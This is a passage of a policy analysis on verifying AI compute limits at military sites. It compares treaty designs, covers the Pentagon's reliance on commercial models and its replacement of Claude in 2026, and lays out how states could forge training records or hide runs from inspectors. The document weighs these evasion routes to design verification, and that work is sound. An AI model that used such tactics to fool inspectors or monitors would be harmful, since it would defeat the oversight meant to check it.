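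Someone forging a training record could, for example, write "training" code that simply loads a finished model hidden in the data, or join pieces of different runs. Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data. But in later phases of training, developers sometimes have the model generate new training data as it learns, and a random order doesn't work then. Inspectors would need other tests for those phases, and researchers have done few experiments even on the simpler ones.

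The army could also honestly declare one model while secretly training another on different chips, so the inspectors have to account for the rest of the chip time too. They could rerun a sample of the army's queries to its finished models, but the army would first have to store those queries, which might include intelligence reports or targets.

Inspectors could also check work other than AI, such as a physics simulation, by repeating part of it, but a nuclear-weapons laboratory would not put its warhead codes on a shared computer. The laboratory could instead run its simulations on machines that are poor at AI and keep those machines outside the treaty. El Capitan would not qualify, because it is good at both simulations and AI.

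### Keeping models and data secret

The trusted computer would be a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the machines and protect them from tampering, so they could trust the results. The army would control the room around the cluster, block radio signals and search people as they left. It would also limit what information could leave, perhaps to one word, "pass" or "fail", for each test.

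Inspectors may need the same type of chip as the army to repeat its work accurately. If the army's own country made those chips, they could contain a hidden function that falsifies the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that the army could also convert its code to run on the inspectors' own chips, which would give a second result to compare.

AI systems might do some of the inspecting inside the cluster. Unlike a human inspector, an AI system can have its memory erased after it investigates something unexpected. Both sides would have to trust the system, though, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when one would be reliable enough.

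These precautions would protect the model well. Its trillion parameters take up about 16 trillion bits, while 1,000 pass-or-fail answers contain at most 1,000 bits. But even a few answers could reveal a lot if the inspectors chose the questions. For example, a rival navy would learn what a model was for from a yes-or-no answer about whether it was trained on recordings of submarines. So both sides would need to agree on the questions in advance.

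The army would also reveal the site's location and capacity, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a good answer for large data centers, which satellites can probably find anyway, but not for small or mobile ones. Power readings could also show when an army was unusually busy. Inspectors might not need the readings immediately, so the host could delay releasing them by several months. Interviews would identify people who work on secret projects, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit them.

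### Four treaty designs compared

A treaty might ban training runs above 10^26 operations and let inspectors check the work at all civilian data centers. Negotiators could exempt military sites completely, count the chips there, cap the total number of military chips, or have inspectors check the work as they do at civilian sites.

Suppose a member state declares 200,000 Rubin chips at civilian sites and, if the treaty requires it, 40,000 at two military bases. It then breaks the treaty twice. At the bases, it uses 4,000 chips for a year to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In an undeclared military building, it uses another 2,500 chips for a year to train a model with almost 1.3 × 10^26. The hidden chips fill 35 racks and draw about 9 megawatts, slightly below the level at which satellites reliably detect data centers.

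| Design | What it proves about the military | Run on declared bases | Hidden building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | Missed | Missed |
| Counted chips | The most that the declared sites could compute | Missed | Missed, unless supply records are very accurate |
| Cap on military chips | That the declared total is below the limit | Missed, unless the cap is very low | Missed, unless supply records are very accurate |
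| Inspected workloads | That declared chips did no prohibited work, within a margin of error | Caught only if the margin is small | Missed, unless inspectors find the building |

Under a full exemption, the state would not have to tell anyone about the 40,000 chips. The exemption's reach would also depend on how the treaty defined "military". If it covered everything on a base, a company could avoid inspection by renting space there. If it covered all military work, the army could train its model at a commercial data center and keep inspectors away from those machines.

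Counting the chips would show that the two bases could perform up to 20 runs at the limit each year, but not whether they had performed any. The count might also help expose the hidden building if inspectors had records of every chip the state had bought. The 2,500 hidden chips are about 1% of all the chips in the country, so the error in those records would have to be well below 1%.

A cap of 30,000 chips would make the state give up a quarter of its declared military computing but leave it more than enough for the secret run. To prevent any run of 10^26 operations within a year, the cap would have to be below about 2,000 Rubin chips, roughly 1% of what the Pentagon's AI Arsenal request could buy. A higher cap could still be worthwhile if the aim were to stop either side from gaining a large lead in military computing.

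Negotiators could set a cap on operations per second rather than on the number of chips, so that it would not loosen as chips got faster. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared limit speed, one to 10^19 operations per second and the other to 10^20. Each of five equal AI Arsenal sites would exceed both limits.

Of the four designs, only workload inspection could catch the run at the bases, but the 4,000 chips are only 10% of the declared military total. If inspectors could explain 90% of the chip time, the whole run would fit into the unexplained 10%. They would have to explain more than 95% to rule out a run of 10^26 operations in a year, and almost 99% for the 170,000 Rubins that AI Arsenal might buy. Baker and colleagues think methods based on external sensors are best suited to cases where a small undeclared fraction would not be a major concern.

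The ban in the Scher draft would be far harder to check this way. In a year, 20 Rubin chips could reach its limit of 10^24 operations, and they would be 0.05% of this state's declared military chips.

Slow network links would make the inspectors' task much easier. Suppose the army used slow links for 36,000 chips that only ran finished models, and kept fast links for the other 4,000. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need half of the fast chips for a year, so inspectors could rule one out by accounting for a little more than half of the fast chips' time that year. This arrangement would suit an army that buys most of its models from companies and has little need to train its own.

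None of these measures would find a hidden building. Under the Scher draft, a state that suspected one could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. That is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, but still leaves enough time to delete a training job. The bigger problem is that the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a visit to its own bases. No single member has such a veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

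### Where the United States and China stand

No agreement between the United States and China appears to limit AI computing or let either country inspect the other's data centers. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The same week, Trump proposed an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, but that system would not check on AI itself. Trump's NSPM-11 memorandum also sets no limit on AI training.

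China has been more willing to discuss international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and since at least 2021 China has urged countries not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority. But it does not appear to have offered to let foreign inspectors into its military data centers, and it gives up little by making a general promise of restraint if nobody can check it.

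The existing declarations on military AI are voluntary and mostly concern how armed forces use it. The United States launched one in February 2023, and more than 50 countries, not including China, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It calls for legal reviews, testing, trained staff and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An army could do all of this and still train a model of any size in secret.

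Support from the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, has weakened at a separate series of summits on military AI. Both endorsed a short statement in The Hague in 2023. In 2024, the United States endorsed a longer one in Seoul, but China did not. Neither joined the 35 countries that endorsed the statement in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Their most specific agreement dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it included no inspections.

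### Espionage, breakout and unequal openness

Armed forces have good reason to fear that a monitoring device could spy on them. Many cryptographers suspect that the NSA once put a hidden weakness into an encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could each build a security processor to the same design, and that the device would lock if the two gave different results. They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but only about a 10% chance if they had altered 100.

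This works better against cheating than against theft, because a country that wants to hide a large training run has to alter many devices, while stealing a model may take only one. An army would therefore have to guard against theft mainly by controlling what leaves the building, as it already does with its own staff and equipment.

Another objection is that a country could obey the treaty for years, build up its stock of chips and then leave, which is known as breakout. The 40,000 military chips in the example could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 18 days, and AI Arsenal's 170,000 could do it in just over four days, so other countries would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues answer that chips in a few declared places are easier to watch and disable, and that the treaty could limit the production of new ones. Destroying the world's AI chips and factories might extend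 the warning time to a decade or more, but they think the loss of useful AI would outweigh this benefit.

This answer is weaker for military sites. The draft allows for chips that the treaty's governing council, which would include China, could switch off remotely. NSPM-11 rules out such control over American military AI. Without a remote switch, other countries might have to attack a base to stop a breakout, which could start a war. A low cap on military chips is a safer way to gain time, since the same run would take 180 days with only 4,000 Rubin chips.

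The United States already publishes far more than China about its military computing, so a treaty that required the same declarations from both would give Washington more new information than Beijing. That is a reason for the United States to want such a treaty and for China to refuse it unless it got something else in return.

Whistleblower programs would probably work less equally across countries than other verification methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee make regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who reported a violation. The Scher draft would also protect whistleblowers from prosecution and offer them asylum. Even so, an engineer in a secret Chinese military unit would take a much greater personal risk than an employee of an American company. Counting chips depends less on a country's politics,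 because inspectors can open the same type of rack and check serial numbers in both countries.

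## Would exempt military computing defeat the rules for everyone else?

Exempting the armed forces probably does little to weaken today's civilian rules, because armed forces mostly run models that private companies train, and the rules apply to those companies. The exemption would matter far more if governments banned or capped large training runs, because a government that wanted a bigger model could then have a company train it at an exempt site.

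### Three views of the exemption

One view is that exempting military computing would leave only a small gap, because armed forces depend on private laboratories. Nguyen's assessment of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on national security AI, describes the US government as a customer of technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He was not writing about compute thresholds, but his point applies to them. If the Pentagon rents or adapts a company's model, a rule that covers the company's training run also covers most of the work behind the military version.

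According to the displacement argument, the gap would grow because companies or governments could move a training run into a classified facility once civilian rules became strict enough to stop it. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that regulation and the difficulty of getting enough compute would discourage secret runs. It also suggests giving the newest chips only to those who take part in the scheme. Neither the regulation nor the chip restriction would do much to stop the American armed forces, which are exempt from the rules and can buy chips at home.

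Defenders of the exemption think it is right even if it leaves a gap, because outside access would expose wartime systems and help rivals. They also worry about delay. The Brennan Center reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires systems whose parts it can replace "at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). Singh objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning the AI arms race, so the public has to rely on figures from people who profit from it.

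### How much of the world's AI computing armed forces own

No public data set appears to give the military share of AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) comes closest, estimating that governments and universities together owned about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in 2025, down from about 60% in 2019. Companies owned about 80% that year. The military share of known machines must therefore be small, though the data could be missing secret ones.

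The Pentagon's plans would change this only slightly. Its $29.5 billion request for the AI Arsenal is about 4% of the $770 billion that the largest cloud companies are on course to invest in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The roughly 170,000 Rubin chips it might buy would equal about 680,000 H100s, or 4.5% of the world's stock, and that share would shrink as companies bought more chips.

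With such a small share of total computing power, an armed force probably could not keep up with the leading laboratories on its own. But it could easily exceed a limit on training compute. One of five equal AI Arsenal sites could train a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about three weeks.

The harder part would be knowing how to train such a model. Laboratories use a lot of computing on experiments before the final run, and they have the data and experienced staff. An armed force would have to hire those people or work with their employer.

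### What military sites do with models

As far as the public record shows, military sites mainly run models rather than train them. Fortune (2026) describes government systems that use a commercial model and keep secret documents in a separate library. The model looks up passages in the library to answer questions but isn't trained on them.

The Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, also relies on commercial models. It had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It started with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

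OpenAI keeps some control over its models even on classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. A regulator with authority over OpenAI could therefore influence what much of the military runs, although the deal does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. NSPM-11 makes that influence less certain because it opposes letting suppliers change or disable such systems without approval.

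The Pentagon also wants companies to adapt their models. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million that called for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". The Intercept reported these terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained through a lawsuit.

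The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that the final contract has no such wording. A later version still has a heading for refining these models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The public can't tell from these documents how much extra training the models received.

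The military could also become less dependent on AI companies. Defense contracts often give the Pentagon the rights to operate and maintain equipment, but not to upgrade it. Trope (2026) explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon wants the right to modify AI systems with or without the original contractor. If it had that right and a copy of the model, it could keep training the model after the company left. It can already do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are only months behind the best commercial ones.

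### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would hold a copy of the company's model and the classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with a clearance would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon wanted to test the plan first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. It isn't publicly known whether any classified training has begun.

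This kind of training might need very little computing. A model with 100 billion active parameters could be trained on 100 billion tokens of secret text, about as much as Maven's users process on the top-secret network in 50 days. At six operations per parameter per token, that would take 6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.06% of California's threshold. One rack of 72 Rubin chips could do that in about six days. Later phases of training, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, could need much more computing.

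The plan is therefore weak evidence that frontier training is moving into classified buildings. The company would still do nearly all the work at its own data center, where civilian rules apply. But the plan would give the Pentagon much of what it needs to move more training there: secure sites, cleared engineers and copies of the best models. The AI Arsenal would add the chips, though budget documents don't specify how large a model the Pentagon would train on them.

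Secrecy inside the Pentagon could limit how widely it uses these models. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. The Pentagon might have to train a separate version for each group of users.

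### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best available test of how much the military depends on private laboratories. In early 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI company whose products were available on classified networks, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

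In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude, which US forces were using in the war with Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). By May 1, the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026).

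On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). The move took about seven months, roughly a month longer than Hegseth had allowed.

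Sankar said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He is not a neutral judge, since Palantir had to make the switch in Maven. Michael was more candid about the earlier arrangement, saying it had been a mistake to rely on a single model.

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models rather than one of its own, which supports the view that it depends on private laboratories. But it does not depend on any particular one. A single company that refuses a military use can delay the Pentagon by some months. A law that applied to every laboratory would be harder to get around, because the Pentagon could not switch to another supplier.

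### When companies would have a reason to move

Moving a frontier training run into a classified building would be expensive. Under the cost assumptions used earlier, a secure one-gigawatt site costs about $10 billion more than an ordinary one. Security clearances normally go only to US citizens, so many of a company's researchers also couldn't work on the run. By comparison, California's SB 53 carries fines of at most $1 million per violation, and companies can comply by publishing documents and reporting incidents. No company appears to have moved its training to avoid such a law, and doing so would make little sense.

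A ban on large training runs would give a company more reason to move its work to an exempt military site, because it could no longer comply and still train the model it wanted. But it would need the government's permission to move into a classified site, and probably a contract. Such moves within one country are therefore mainly a danger when the government itself wants to get around the rule, or when the exemption is so broad that it covers any private data center on a base. A legislature could fix the second problem by exempting only work that an armed force had ordered.

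The problem is more serious between countries. If a treaty capped civilian training but exempted armed forces, each government could suspect the others of moving their best labs' work onto military bases. Even a government that preferred to obey the cap might then start its own program to avoid falling behind.

### Models that return to civilian use

Models and methods can move between military and civilian work fairly easily. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that the gap between the two kinds of AI is unusually small. It warns that governments may respond with excessive controls on civilian research, such as publication bans.

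A model trained on secrets would probably stay classified, because language models can repeat passages from their training data and nobody can check every answer a model might give. A model trained only on public data in the same building would not have this problem. A company could train such a model there, copy it, train one copy further on secrets and sell the other.

Under the EU's AI Act, whoever put that copy on the market would have a provider's usual duties, including notifying the Commission of a model above the threshold and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission would learn about the model only after someone had trained it and perhaps used it in secret for a year.

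California's law might not cover some of these models even at release, because it applies only to developers that have themselves trained a model above its threshold. If a government laboratory trained such a model and gave it to a small company, the company would probably not count as a frontier developer. A large AI company would probably already be covered because of its other models.

Civilian agencies might also use a model that never leaves the exempt site. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the AI Arsenal would support AI throughout the federal government. A tax or immigration office could then depend on a model that no civilian regulator knew about while it was being trained. Under the EU's approach, civilian use would end the military exemption, but US law has no equivalent general rule.

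Companies can also learn from military work without taking a model from it. The Intercept found that the four 2025 contracts allow them to receive test data and briefings on military missions "to inform development / release of technologies". An engineer who discovered a better training method at a classified site might be able to use it back at the company the next day, unless the method was secret. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not cover this transfer of knowledge.

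### How much access would endanger the military

The Pentagon already lets some outsiders close to its operations. The Intercept reports that OpenAI's amended contract allows the company's engineers to work in "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". This weakens the claim that any outside access is too dangerous. But the Pentagon chose these outsiders to help it and can send them away. An independent auditor would have different loyalties, and a foreign inspector might report to a rival's intelligence service.

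The danger also depends on what the outsider sees. A cleared domestic auditor who checked the number of chips and the size of the largest training job would not need to see targets or battle plans. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the models, the questions soldiers ask them and the location of mobile computers.

### Evidence that would count against each view

| View | What would count against it |
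|---|---|
| Dependence on companies keeps the gap small | An armed force trains a model near the frontier itself, or keeps improving a company's model without the company |
| Strict civilian rules would push training into exempt sites | A rule stops runs that companies wanted to do, and several years later neither they nor their governments have moved the work to military sites |
| Outside access would expose wartime systems and help rivals | Independent auditors check military computing for several years without a damaging leak |

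An armed force might keep its own frontier model secret, so the lack of public evidence for one proves little. Large orders for the very fast links that training needs, or job advertisements for engineers with experience of frontier training, would suggest that the Pentagon was planning more than adapting existing models.

The displacement argument has not had a real test, because no law yet forbids large training runs. Companies' behavior under the current reporting laws is weak evidence of what they would do under a ban.

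The Pentagon could test the security argument for the exemption fairly cheaply by letting a few outside auditors with security clearances check the chips and job logs at one site. A serious leak caused by the audit would be good evidence for the exemption. Without such a trial, the public has to take the Pentagon's word that outside audits are dangerous.
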